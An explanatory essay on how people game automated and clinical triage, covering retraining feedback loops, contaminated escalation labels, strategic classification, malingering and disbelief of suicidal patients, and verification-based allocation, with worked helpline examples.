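Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε, the sensitivity, is the most the data distribution can shift per unit change in θ. Strong convexity, γ, is the least curvature the loss can have around its minimum, and smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change. When the loss curves sharply, a modest shift in the data can't move the best model far. When the condition holds, each round of retraining shrinks the distance to the stable point to at most εβ/γ times its previous value. If any of the three requirements fails, retraining may never settle.

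### A bar that rises every month

Suppose a helpline counts a message as urgent when its score is above a bar, and resets the bar each month to the average urgency that callers displayed. With the bar at 0, callers are honest and the average is 0.5. For every point on the bar, the average rises by 0.6, because some callers exaggerate to clear it. So

next bar = 0.5 + 0.6 × last bar.

The bar rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.8 and 0.98 over the first three resets, and eventually settles at 1.25. By then callers' language has become more urgent, but their average need is still 0.5, and the other 0.75 is exaggeration. A caller who scores 1.0 without exaggerating clears the bar after each of the first three resets but fails after the fourth, when it reaches 1.09, even though their problem is the same.

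An average is the number with the smallest mean squared distance from the data. For squared-distance loss, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that the response is below 1.

| Response to each point on the bar | Bar after 3 months | After 12 months | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 0.98 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.36 | 3.59 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 6 | Never |
| 1.2 | 1.82 | 19.8 | Never |

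A scale with a maximum would stop the rise, but only by crowding callers near the top. In this example, the stable bar is also optimal, because the loss measures only how well the bar matches the urgency callers display. It doesn't count the effort they waste or the honest people who no longer qualify.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies the same kind of recursion, in which each new model is a fixed part plus a multiple of the last model. One of his results would let the helpline calculate how strongly callers respond to the bar from three successive values of it. The bar rose by 0.3 and then by 0.18, so the response is 0.18/0.3 = 0.6 and the honest average is 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. The method assumes that need and the response both stay constant. If a flu outbreak or a service failure makes callers needier in the meantime, part of the rise reflects real need and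 the calculation gives the wrong answer.

Hardt also shows that penalising large predictions, known as regularisation, can make retraining converge no matter how strong a positive response is. With a response of 1.2, the helpline could divide each month's average by 1.5 before using it as the bar, which would then settle at 1.67. But callers would display an average urgency of 2.5, four-fifths of it exaggeration, and a bar so far below the average would probably let through more people than the staff could see. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, extra regularisation can also eliminate the meaningful stable points.

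It also proves that once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding a stable model is in general as hard as finding an equilibrium in an arbitrary game, which is unlikely to have an efficient solution. This holds even with squared loss and a linear response. A stable model may be hard to find for a gatekeeper with thousands of parameters, even though a single bar is easy to work out by hand.

### Responses that jump

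The convergence condition assumes that a small change in the model produces a small change in the data. Gatekeepers that escalate at a threshold break this assumption, because a tiny change in a score can decide whether a person steps in. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) calls such restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice". *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives some evidence from Wisconsin's public schools, which offered help to students whose predicted chance of graduating fell below a cutoff. The actual chance of graduating jumped at that cutoff.

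Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which a sudden jump in outcomes at a threshold keeps retraining from settling. In triage terms, suppose a model estimates how often a certain billing problem ends badly if the bot handles it. When the estimate is above one half, a person steps in and every case ends well. Otherwise the bot keeps the cases and they all end badly. If the estimate starts at 1, a person steps in, so the next training set contains no bad endings and the new estimate is 0. The bot then handles the cases, they end badly, and the next retraining returns the estimate to 1.

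Farina and Perdomo prove that an organisation can always achieve stability by choosing at random among successive versions of its model, provided a suitable learning method produced them. In the billing example, it could choose with equal probability between an estimate just above one half and one just below. No other estimate would fit the results better, but half the cases would end badly when a person could have rescued all of them. A stable model can therefore still be a bad gatekeeper. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) similarly concludes that accuracy is always achievable, even when predictions influence outcomes, but often undesirable.

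The random approach originally required releasing a great many versions of the model. This is a problem because, as Farina and Perdomo point out, a large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their newer method needs exponentially fewer releases to reach high precision.

### When the label records the performance

Retraining also requires labels, the answers that the model should learn to predict. Few organisations know which requests were really urgent, so they may be tempted to use what they did record, such as whether a case was escalated or how long it took. SupportLogic (2026), which sells software that predicts escalations, describes combining five ways companies track escalations into a single "escalation label stream".

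Escalation labels are reasonable for predicting escalations, but if an organisation treats them as labels for urgency, it trains the new model as if the gatekeeper's old decisions were all correct. Suppose 1,000 people contact a helpline in a month, 100 of them with a serious problem, and the gatekeeper escalates everyone who sounds angry.

| | 200 angry callers | 800 calm callers |
|---|---|---|
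| Have a serious problem | 20% | 7.5% |
| Count as urgent if "escalated" means "urgent" | 100% | 0% |

Anger is a weak sign of need here, and 60 of the 100 serious cases are among the calm callers, but the label makes anger look like a perfect sign. If another 100 callers with minor problems learn to sound angry, the true share of serious cases among angry callers falls to 13 percent, while the labelled share stays at 100 percent.

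Handling time has a similar flaw. Alibaba's emotional escalations took much longer than comparable chats, so a model trained to treat long chats as urgent would learn to favour angry customers.

A system at ByteDance shows how such labels arise. *TickIt* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that follows support chats on the company's cloud platform and alerts staff to system failures, intense complaints and other serious matters. Between August and December 2024, it escalated 2,012 of 20,066 tickets. Staff can vote on whether an alert was justified. If they don't vote but follow the link into the chat, the system counts the escalation as appropriate, although they may have joined only to check whether it was.

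Staff voted on 472 tickets, about 81 percent of them favourably. Liu and colleagues retrained the model on 312 of these tickets and 148 they had labelled before launch, then tested it on the other 160 voted-on tickets. The retrained model caught 91.2 percent of the test tickets that deserved escalation, up from 82.1 percent. But one version of the system or another had already escalated every ticket in the test, so the test could not detect customers whom both had missed. Liu and colleagues did not study gaming, but a customer who feigned fury well enough to bring a manager into the chat could still have added a favourable label to the data.

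The problem is more serious in medicine. In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) describe an intensive-care model that wrongly classes a patient as terminally ill. Doctors switch to palliative care, the patient may therefore die early, and the record appears to confirm the prediction. Over repeated updates, a model can end up predicting its own outputs. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) had earlier found, in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, that AUC, a common score for how well a model ranks cases, is misleading when such feedback loops exist, and that the false alarm rate is a more reliable way to detect them.

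Hardt is more optimistic. If part of a label doesn't depend on the model, suitable retraining converges on the ranking that this part implies, even when the model's own influence is much larger. In his example, clicks depend 90 percent on where a platform displays an item and 10 percent on the item's quality, and retraining eventually settles on ranking items by quality.

In triage, however, the part of the signal that doesn't depend on the model may reflect something other than need. If angry calls take longer whatever the gatekeeper does, anger is part of that stable signal. The ranking can also be wrong when feedback is stronger for some kinds of request than for others. In Hardt's equations, a case with a fixed part s and feedback r settles at s/(1 − r). If s is need, a request with s = 0.5 and r = 0.6 settles at 1.25, above a request with greater need, s = 0.8, but weaker feedback, r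 = 0.2, which settles at 1.0.

### Labels from outside the loop

Outcome labels record what happened later, such as whether a disputed charge proved to be an error or whether a patient needed hospital treatment within a week. The outcome must be one that the performance doesn't influence, such as a billing error, which an angry tone can't create. A refund is a poor choice because some employees pay angrier customers more.

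Good care can also distort outcome labels. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors act on the warning and prevent the drop, so the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. A triage model retrained on records like those could learn to ignore the cases in which a person helped most. Accuracy measured after launch can be misleading for the same reason. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can remain accurate while doing harm, and that a model that gets worse at telling cases apart may be doing good.

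A random sample of requests avoids this problem if reviewers judge need when the request arrives, before anyone has helped. The helpline in the table could send 5 percent of all requests to a reviewer, whatever their score. That is 50 a month, about 10 from angry callers and 40 from calm ones. One month's sample is too small to be useful, but after a year the helpline would have reviewed about 120 angry callers and 480 calm ones. That is enough to estimate the rate of serious problems to within roughly 7 percentage points for angry callers and 2 for calm ones. The 40 extra reviews a month equal a fifth of the helpline's current escalations, which is a substantial amount of extra work. Reviewers would also have to check the facts, because anger can sway them too.

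*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a related method, the hold-out set, in which some people receive standard care regardless of what the model predicts. Their outcomes provide unbiased training data. Hold-out sets are difficult to implement in health care. Random review is easier to defend in triage because it gives people extra attention instead of ignoring a warning about them.

The randomly reviewed sample doesn't have to be large relative to the contaminated data. Hardt analyses language models that train on a mixture of real text and text from earlier models, and the same arithmetic applies to labels. If 10 percent of each month's labels come from random review and the rest repeat the last model's predictions, the error shrinks by a tenth each month, to 28 percent of its original size after a year.

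That figure assumes the operators discard old data. If they keep everything and add each month's labels in the same proportions, progress eventually slows so much that halving the error takes about a thousand times as many rounds. Reviewed cases added to a huge archive of old escalations will therefore have little effect.

Random review corrects the labels but doesn't stop people from exaggerating. It would show the helpline that a displayed urgency of 1.25 now goes with an average need of 0.5. Once the helpline adjusted its scores, callers would have a new rule to respond to.

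### What researchers have measured

None of the measurements found from 2025 and 2026 covers a live triage system that people game and operators retrain. The nearest real deployment is ByteDance's, where nobody measured gaming. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) uses real data from Germany's public employment service, but as an illustration of mathematical bounds on how well models generalise. Colacci (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, looks at retraining in clinical practice and suggests that removing outcomes the model may have influenced could reduce contamination. That contamination comes from clinicians responding to predictions, and the paper doesn't suggest that patients were performing.

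Most of the other evidence is simulated. Perdomo and colleagues used real credit records but simulated how borrowers would respond to the model. The retrained model stabilized within a few rounds when those responses were weak, but not when they were very strong. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports a simulation in which a hospital model lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity, its ability to correctly identify patients who are not at risk, after a single retraining. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a simulated recommender whose decisions altered the outcomes it later trained on. Its errors eventually stopped growing, but it had converged on the altered outcomes, overestimating one group and underestimating the other.

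Organisations could test for the label problem before putting a model into use. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a way to detect, while people are still labelling the training data, whether predictions change the labels. A helpline could try something similar by attaching randomly chosen urgency scores to old cases and asking staff to classify the cases. If staff called the same case urgent more often when it carried a high score, their labels would partly reflect the score rather than the case itself.

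## How suspicion and inflation harm people in genuine distress

Gaming triage does two kinds of harm to people who describe their problems honestly. Inflation raises the threshold they have to reach, because other people are claiming more urgency. Suspicion leads gatekeepers and clinicians to discount what everybody says, because they expect exaggeration. An organisation that fights inflation by becoming more suspicious can easily reduce the first harm while increasing the second.

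### When most callers exaggerate

In the earlier helpline example, 1,000 callers competed for 200 slots, and all of them would exaggerate if it paid. Suppose instead that 20 percent never exaggerate, perhaps because they have scruples, are too exhausted, or don't know that it helps. Their needs are spread from 0 to 1 like everyone else's. The other 800 will still exaggerate by up to 0.2, so at a threshold of T they pass if their need is above T − 0.2. The threshold that fills the slots solves

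800(1.2 − T) + 200(1 − T) = 200,

which gives T = 0.96.

Forty of the honest callers have needs above 0.8 and would all get a slot if everyone reported honestly, but only 8 of them get through. The other 32 slots go to exaggerators with needs between 0.76 and 0.80, while all 160 exaggerators with needs above 0.8 keep theirs. An exaggerator with a need of 0.77 therefore gets a slot ahead of an honest caller with a need of 0.95.

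| Callers who never exaggerate | Threshold | Honest callers among the neediest 200 | Get through | Shut out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.98 | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| 20% | 0.96 | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 160 | 128 | 32 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 180 | 162 | 18 |

In this example, an honest caller in great need has a chance of getting through equal to the share of callers who are honest. The helpline shuts out the largest number of these callers when half of all callers exaggerate. When nine in ten exaggerate, it wrongly turns away only 18 honest people per 1,000 callers. A manager could overlook so few, but they are nine-tenths of the honest callers who most needed help.

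People who play their problems down do worse still. Someone whose signal is 0.1 below their need would pass an honest threshold of 0.8 if their need were above 0.9. They could never pass a threshold of 0.96, because their strongest possible signal is 0.9.

### What a stricter threshold costs

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) measures this kind of harm. It defines the social burden of a rule as the average minimum effort deserving people would need to make to be accepted, including those who would give up instead. In the paper's model, any threshold that is more accurate than the ordinary one when people game the system also increases the social burden.

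The burden can grow quickly in the original helpline, where everyone exaggerates when it benefits them. The helpline's rule accepts everyone who passes, as in Milli and colleagues' model.

| Threshold | People wrongly accepted | Average burden on the neediest 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 200 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 0.125 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 prevents 100 mistakes and adds 0.125 to the burden. Raising it again to 1.0 prevents another 100 mistakes but adds three times as much to the burden. Milli and colleagues recommend a threshold between the two extremes for an aid organisation after a disaster. Its resources are limited, so it can't ignore gaming, but the people it exists to help may find it extremely hard to change how they look to the software.

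The burden also falls unequally. If one group finds faking κ times as hard as another and the groups are otherwise alike, its burden is κ times as large. On the helpline, a group that finds faking twice as hard bears an extra burden of 0.125 at a threshold of 0.9 and 0.5 at 1.0.

A group can also start with weaker signals. Milli and colleagues describe an employer who treats grammatical errors in an application as a sign of carelessness, although a careful applicant may make them when writing in a second language. In 301,536 US credit scores, they also found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did the same. A lender that raised its threshold to resist gaming would therefore widen the gap in burden between these two groups. The scores are real, but the researchers assumed how difficult it is for a borrower to raise one.

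These results may overstate how strict the best threshold is. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt assume that people respond imperfectly to a rule, and find that the best rule then imposes a lower social burden.

Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, study who gets the wrong decision when faking is harder for some groups than others. An organisation that knows about this difference but must apply one rule to everybody makes only two kinds of mistake. It accepts some undeserving people from the group that fakes easily and rejects some deserving people from the other group. The earlier example of fluent and awkward callers fits this pattern. A threshold of 1.0 would have sorted the fluent callers perfectly, and 0.84 would have done the same for the awkward callers, so the actual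 threshold of 0.92 was too low for the fluent callers and too high for the awkward ones.

Hu and colleagues show that helping the disadvantaged group send stronger signals can backfire, because the organisation responds by raising its threshold. In some cases the disadvantaged and advantaged groups both end up worse off, and only the organisation gains.

A milder version of this occurs at the helpline if a charity coaches the awkward callers until they exaggerate as easily as the fluent ones. The threshold rises from 0.92 to 1.0, and the right 200 people get the slots. The number of awkward callers who get through rises from 60 to 100, but their total effort on faking rises from 10 to 50, so as a group they gain nothing. The fluent callers lose 40 slots and put in as much effort as before.

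Helping people tell the truth may work better than helping them exaggerate. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) finds that subsidies can reduce disparities between groups when they make real improvement easier but don't change how hard it is to fake. In triage, the nearest equivalent would be helping people describe their problems accurately, for example by providing an interpreter or an advocate.

*Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (Keswani and Celis, 2022) shows that a rule can select the same share of two groups even when people in one group must put in more effort to be selected. One of its examples is Black activists who reword harmless posts to get them past moderation software. An audit that counted only how many posts survived would miss that effort.

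### What a lie detector does to honest claims

An organisation can try to detect false claims instead of raising its threshold. Suppose 1,000 people make urgent claims and 100 of them are feigning. A detector, which could be software or a clinician's judgement, catches 80 percent of the feigned claims and wrongly flags 10 percent of the genuine ones. It flags 80 feigned claims and 90 genuine ones, so more than half of the people it flags are telling the truth.

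| Share of claims feigned | Fakes flagged | Genuine claims flagged | Genuine share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 86% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 70% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 53% |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 33% |
| 30% | 240 | 70 | 23% |

A flag from the same detector is much less likely to be right where faking is rare. An organisation that overestimates how many people fake will also overestimate how often its flags are right. Penalising everyone flagged would punish the 90 people with genuine claims along with the 80 who faked.

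A flag can still be useful when the queue is full. Suppose staff can see 500 of the 1,000 claimants. If they choose at random from everyone, about 450 of the people they see will be genuine. If they choose at random from only the 830 unflagged claimants, about 488 will be genuine, 38 more than before. But the 90 genuine claimants who were wrongly flagged go from an even chance of help to none. Callers might accept such a rule in advance if the mistakes were random, but a person whose manner or history triggers the flag once will probably trigger it again.

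A more accurate test would help, but such tests take a long time. *Malingering in the Emergency Setting* (Zwick, Sharp and colleagues, 2021) describes a 172-question structured interview that reportedly catches 80 percent of people who feign psychiatric symptoms and wrongly flags only 3 percent of the rest. In the example, it would flag 80 people who are faking and 27 who are not. But each interview takes 30 to 40 minutes, so testing all 1,000 people would take more than 500 hours. A later analysis also suggested that the interview is less accurate than its reputation, and Zwick and colleagues know of no formal studies of such tests in emergency departments.

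Unaided judgement is worse than a test. Zwick and colleagues cite a 2006 review in which detectives, forensic psychologists and other professionals were no better than anyone else at spotting lies. A clinician who uses a test should also give weight to a pass. In the example, 98 percent of the people the detector doesn't flag are genuine, but *Experts' Failure to Consider the Negative Predictive Power of Symptom Validity Tests* argues that experts tend to neglect the evidence a pass provides.

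Another approach is to ask for details that somebody could verify. Ribatti, Lanciano and Curci (2026), in *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach*, asked 410 people to write to a doctor about having Covid, though half had never had it. Honest writers gave 11 checkable details on average when warned that someone might check their account, and fewer than 5 without the warning. People who were making it up gave between 2 and 3 either way.

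That is encouraging for claims that appointments and test results can confirm. But the fakers had nothing at stake, and in an earlier study of feigned symptoms, a similar warning led fakers to invent details. Other people can confirm little about someone's despair, and a person in crisis may struggle to give a clear account of anything.

### Suicidal statements in the emergency department

Doubtful claims are especially hard to handle in emergency psychiatry because no scan or blood test shows whether somebody is suicidal. Clinicians who judge wrongly may use up a scarce bed on a false claim or contribute to a death by dismissing a true one. They do most of this triage themselves, so the evidence concerns their decisions rather than those of automated systems.

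Doctors often suspect patients of faking. In *Malingering in the Psychiatric Emergency Department* (2018), Rumschik and Appel report on 405 patients at one emergency programme over a month. Malingering means feigning or exaggerating symptoms for an outside benefit, such as shelter or medication. The psychiatrists suspected it to some degree in a third of patients, and strongly or definitely in 20 percent. In the strongly suspected group, they doubted suicidal thinking more often than any other symptom, at 58 percent.

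Suspicion affected patients' care. The hospital admitted only 4 percent of the strongly suspected patients, and doctors tended to discharge them immediately. When doctors were less sure, they tended to keep the patient for observation. Among all suspected patients, those whose doubtful symptom was suicidal thinking were more likely to be admitted, presumably because doctors feared being wrong.

The study measured what doctors believed, so it can't show how many patients were feigning. Zwick and colleagues cite research in which 10 to 12 percent of adults admitted for suicidality later acknowledged malingering. That research covered only patients who had been admitted, and some who malingered may not have confessed, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the study's. Still, many of the patients doctors suspected could have been genuine.

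The best-known follow-up, Lambert and Bonner's *Characteristics and six-month outcome of patients who use suicide threats* (1996), began at a hospital for US military veterans. It compared 45 patients it classed as contingently suicidal with 92 other suicidal patients. Contingent patients had either tied a suicidal statement to the decision about admission or later acknowledged exaggerating to get in. They were more often homeless, dependent on drugs or alcohol, or in legal trouble. After six months, suicide attempts were uncommon in both groups.

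Lambert (2002), in *Seven-Year Outcomes of Patients Evaluated for Suicidality*, went back to the records.

| Over seven years | Contingent group (45) | Other suicidal patients (92) |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or highly suspected suicides | 0 | 10 |
| Patients with a serious suicide attempt | 4 | 17 |
| Deaths from any cause | 2 | 18 |

If the ten suicides had been distributed at random among the 137 patients, all ten would have fallen outside the contingent group less than 2 percent of the time, so the classification was probably related to risk to some degree. But even if the contingent patients' true risk of suicide were a few percent, a group of 45 would quite often have no suicides by chance. About one in eleven of them also made an attempt serious enough to put them in hospital.

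Lambert called the findings tentative. Most of the patients were middle-aged men, and the hospital could not trace everybody who moved away. Homeless patients are harder to follow, so the records may have missed more deaths in the contingent group. The study also doesn't show what happens when a hospital turns such patients away, because it didn't assign anyone to be refused, and some of them may have survived because the hospital admitted them.

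Someone who says they fear what they will do if they have to leave the hospital can be describing a real danger, even though it depends on the decision to discharge them. Chunarova, Migliaccio and Raai (2026), in *Malingering in Psychiatric Admission. Safety vs. Secondary Gain*, call conditional suicidality a common way to malinger, but note that psychiatry has no standard guidelines for assessing suspected malingering, so doctors decide case by case.

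Wrongly disbelieving someone can have grave consequences. Goldman-Mellor, Olfson and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Suicide and Other Mortality With Emergency Department Presentation*, followed 67,379 people who went to California emergency departments with suicidal thoughts but no self-harm. Within a year, 254 had died by suicide, about 31 times as many as expected among Californians of the same age, sex and ethnicity. Among people who had harmed themselves, suicides were about 57 times the expected number.

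In absolute terms, that is roughly 4 deaths for every 1,000 people with suicidal thoughts. At that rate, there is about a 30 percent chance that at least one of the 90 genuine claimants whom the detector wrongly flagged would die by suicide within a year. Believing them would not prevent every such death. But a hospital that turned them away would be very unlikely to see the consequences of any single decision, so it could easily think the detector was working.

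### Exaggerating a real problem

People who game triage and people in distress are often the same people. Clinicians distinguish pure malingering, which is inventing symptoms, from partial malingering, which is exaggerating real ones, as some people with schizophrenia may do. *Malingering of Psychotic Symptoms in Psychiatric Settings* (Bellman, Chinthalapally et al., 2022) reports the view that partial malingering is more common and pure malingering quite rare. This is expert opinion, since nobody has systematically studied the subtypes or established how common each is.

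A helpline caller with a need of 0.77 who presents a signal of 0.96 is gaming the system, but still has a greater need than 77 percent of callers. If the gatekeeper detects the exaggeration and rejects the call, it treats that person as if they needed nothing. Correcting the score to 0.77 would be fairer, but the gatekeeper would have to know how much the caller exaggerated, which is harder than knowing that they did.

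Even an invented symptom can come from a serious need. Zwick and colleagues cite an emergency department study in which almost half of the patients suspected of malingering appeared to want food or shelter. They describe malingering as a way to adapt to severe stress. They suggest that staff avoid accusations, ask what else might be wrong and explain what help is available. Lambert and Bonner argue that a hospital stay should not substitute for social services, addiction treatment or legal help. Zwick and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested their advice, which also depends on a shelter having room.

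Mixed feelings can also make genuine distress look faked. *How is suicide risk assessed in healthcare settings in the UK?* describes practitioners trying to work out which patients are "truly suicidal", and warns against assuming that a suicidal person can't also want to live. Someone who feels both may sound desperate at one moment and make plans for next week at another, and a gatekeeper that looks for contradictions could mistake this for lying.

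*Implying implausibility and undermining versus accepting peoples' experiences of suicidal ideation* (Bergen, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2023) analyses videos of five assessments in an English emergency department. In three, the practitioner undermined the patient's account, for instance by contrasting it with the patient's earlier statement that they were coping. Some questions implied that asking for help was a sign that the patient did not intend to die, reasoning that would count against anyone who comes to an emergency department.

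The researchers chose these three assessments from 46 because they were particularly clear examples, so the three don't show how often this happens. Patients reported that being disbelieved made them more distressed, less hopeful and less likely to seek help in another crisis. If honest people stop coming while determined fakers keep trying, the share of false claims rises, and staff see their suspicion confirmed.

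### Whose distress is disbelieved

Some patients are suspected of faking more often than others. Functional neurological disorder causes seizures, weakness and other symptoms that patients can't control but that can look voluntary. In *Clinical and demographic associations of recorded feigning in functional neurological disorder*, Berlot, Pollak and colleagues (2025) searched a large international network of health records and found that 1.36 percent of patients with the disorder were recorded as malingering after their diagnosis, compared with 0.17 percent of people with multiple sclerosis and 0.42 percent of people with depression.

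Among patients with the disorder, the malingering label was more common for men, Black patients and people who had had HIV, viral hepatitis or a sexually transmitted disease. Frequent contact with doctors could explain part of this, since it gives doctors more chances to apply the label. To account for this, Berlot and colleagues used comparison conditions that carry less stigma but need similar follow-up. They concluded that bias was a possible explanation, though the records can't show which labels were correct.

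Patients with the label also had higher mortality. They had more physical and psychiatric illnesses and more poverty, so the label may not have contributed to their deaths. But it clearly didn't identify people who had little wrong with them.

Patients are also treated unequally when nobody has recorded a suspicion about them. *Race, Healthcare, and Health Disparities* reports that Black adults in the United States had the highest rate of emergency visits for mental health between 2018 and 2020, waited longer, and were less likely to be admitted or transferred to another hospital. It also reports that doctors sedate and restrain Black patients more often. Some of the difference in admissions could arise because people without a regular doctor bring milder problems to the emergency department, but that would not explain the more frequent sedation and restraint.

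Clinicians can also believe that someone is distressed but misread the cause. *Disparities in Mental Health Care* summarises a study of one American hospital where African American patients were more likely than white patients to be diagnosed with schizophrenia, and less likely to be diagnosed with a mood or anxiety disorder. In population surveys, schizophrenia is equally common in both groups. A patient whose depression looks like psychosis to the staff may get urgent attention but the wrong treatment.

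Pain is as hard to verify as suicidal thinking. In sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder most common in people of African descent, blocked blood vessels cause attacks of severe pain that no laboratory test can measure. Patients often need opioids, and experienced patients know which drug and dose have worked before. Staff watching for people seeking drugs can mistake that knowledge for a warning sign.

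Software that rates emotion could also introduce errors, and Keswani and Celis cite evidence of bias in such tools. Even a modest error can do a lot of damage when other people exaggerate. Suppose the helpline's software underrates the urgency of 200 of its 1,000 callers by 0.1, perhaps because of their dialect or because they are writing in a second language.

| What callers do | Neediest 40 in the misread group who get through |
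|---|---|
| Everyone is honest and the software reads everyone correctly | 40 |
| Everyone is honest, but the software misreads this group | 24 |
| The software reads everyone correctly, but only this group stays honest | 8 |
| The software misreads this group, and only this group stays honest | 0 |

In the last row, the other 800 callers push the threshold to 0.95, but nobody in the misread group can send a signal above 0.9. The numbers are the same if the software is accurate and the 200 callers understate their problems by 0.1.

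People understate their distress for many reasons. Bellman and colleagues describe psychiatric patients who hide symptoms to get a job, leave hospital or keep custody of a child, or because of paranoia or a wish to seem normal. Bergen and colleagues cite research in which fear of seeming to fake was a major barrier to seeking care. People who play down their distress to avoid being accused of faking then look less urgent than those who exaggerate.

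### Software that ranks people in crisis

Some text-based crisis lines use software to move the messages that look most dangerous to the front of the queue. Whether a person says they are suicidal can't help much with this ranking. *Clinical characteristics and suicidal ideation as predictors of suicide* (Hayward, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,000 referrals to psychiatric services and found suicidal thoughts in 76.4 percent of the emergency cases, but these thoughts were only very weakly associated with later suicide. This is compatible with the Californian figures, because those compared patients with the general population, while the 2025 study compared them with other psychiatric patients.

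If a crisis line got a similar mix, about 76 of every 100 messages would mention suicidal thoughts. If it could answer only 30 of the 100 right away, the software would have to choose among those 76 using finer signals, such as tone, detail and past contacts, which are the most prone to exaggeration, understatement and misreading.

Training the software on later suicides would create a different problem. Among the Californian patients with suicidal thoughts, the suicide rate was more than twice as high for men as for women and about four times as high for white patients as for Black patients. Software that learned these patterns could put a Black woman behind a white man who had described the same distress. Suicide is also an incomplete measure of need, because a person can benefit greatly from a conversation even if they would have survived without it.

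A crisis line that ranks people can be more trusting than a hospital that must grant or refuse a bed. Suppose 30 people are waiting, 3 of them feigning urgency, and a counsellor becomes free every 4 minutes. If the line believes everyone, each person feigning urgency adds 4 minutes to the wait of everyone behind them, and the average wait is about an hour. The detector described earlier would move roughly 5 people to the back, about half of them genuine. The others would wait around 10 minutes less on average, while those at the back would wait nearly two hours, or longer if new callers kept going ahead of them.

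The balance is different for consumer chatbots, because few of their conversations involve a crisis. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 comes from someone at risk of suicide, and the software detects 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. In a million conversations, it would flag 900 from people at risk and 9,990 from others, many of whom might be writing fiction or worrying about a friend. Reviewing every flagged conversation for ten minutes would take a person more than 1,800 hours.

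Showing a crisis line's number takes almost no staff time, so a chatbot can do it at the slightest sign of danger, and false alarms matter little. But the user still has to contact the line, join another queue and explain everything again, which is hardest for people who struggled to say anything the first time.

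## Checking claims, lotteries and guaranteed chances

Raising the threshold and trying to spot liars both turn away honest people. A helpline can instead check some claims and give callers who claim no urgency a real chance of reaching a human. Economists study this as a problem of allocating scarce places without prices when an organisation can verify what people say. In their models, checks and guaranteed chances can partly replace each other. The better people's chances are without claiming urgency, the fewer claims the organisation has to check.

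### One place to give away

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, study an organisation with one place to give and several people who want it. Only the people know how much good choosing them would do. The organisation can pay to check a claim, which reveals the truth, and anyone it catches lying gets nothing.

Under the best rule, the organisation picks a favoured person before anyone makes a claim. If no one else's claim, minus the cost of checking it, reaches a set threshold, the favoured person gets the place and the organisation checks nobody. Otherwise, it checks whichever claim is highest after subtracting the checking cost, and gives that person the place if the claim is true. In the first case, the favoured person needs no check because they would get the place whatever they said. If nothing distinguishes the callers in advance, the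 organisation can make the choice of favourite fairer by drawing lots, without losing anything.

Chen, Hu and Yang (2022), in *Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification*, describe a version with a single claimant. Suppose a caller's need is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a check costs 0.08 on the same scale, and an hour of the human's time is worth R if spent on other work. Checks are then worthwhile only when staff have something fairly valuable to do instead. When R is below 0.32, the helpline does best to put every caller through unchecked. When R is higher, it should check everyone who claims a need of at least R + 0.08 and turn away the rest. At an R of 0.4, the average gain per caller is 0.135 with checking and 0.1 with putting everyone through. At an R of 0.2, it is 0.26 with checking and 0.3 with putting everyone through.

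### How many claims to check

Most helplines have many places and too little time to verify every claim. Erlanson and Kleiner (2024), in *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification*, model this with m identical places, n people and k checks, where k is smaller than m. Their example is work permits for skilled immigrants. Checks are again perfect, and anyone caught lying gets no place. The organisation checks only people who are due a place, because checking anyone else achieves nothing.

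People tell the truth if, for every claim they could make,

A ≥ P − φ.

P is the chance that someone who makes the claim gets a place. A is the chance that they are due a place and also face a check. The guaranteed chance, φ, is the lowest chance anyone has of getting a place. A liar gets a place only if they are due one and escape the check, which happens with probability P − A. An honest person has a chance of at least φ.

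Suppose a helpline serves urgent claimants with probability 0.9 and everyone else with probability 0.3. Let A be the probability that it selects an urgent claimant for service and checks the claim first. A caller with a minor problem who falsely claims urgency then gets through with probability 0.9 − A. Keeping this at or below 0.3 requires A to be at least 0.6, which means checking two-thirds of the urgent claimants the helpline serves.

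| Guaranteed chance | Chance of being served and checked, at least | Share of served urgent claims to check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 89% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 67% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0% |

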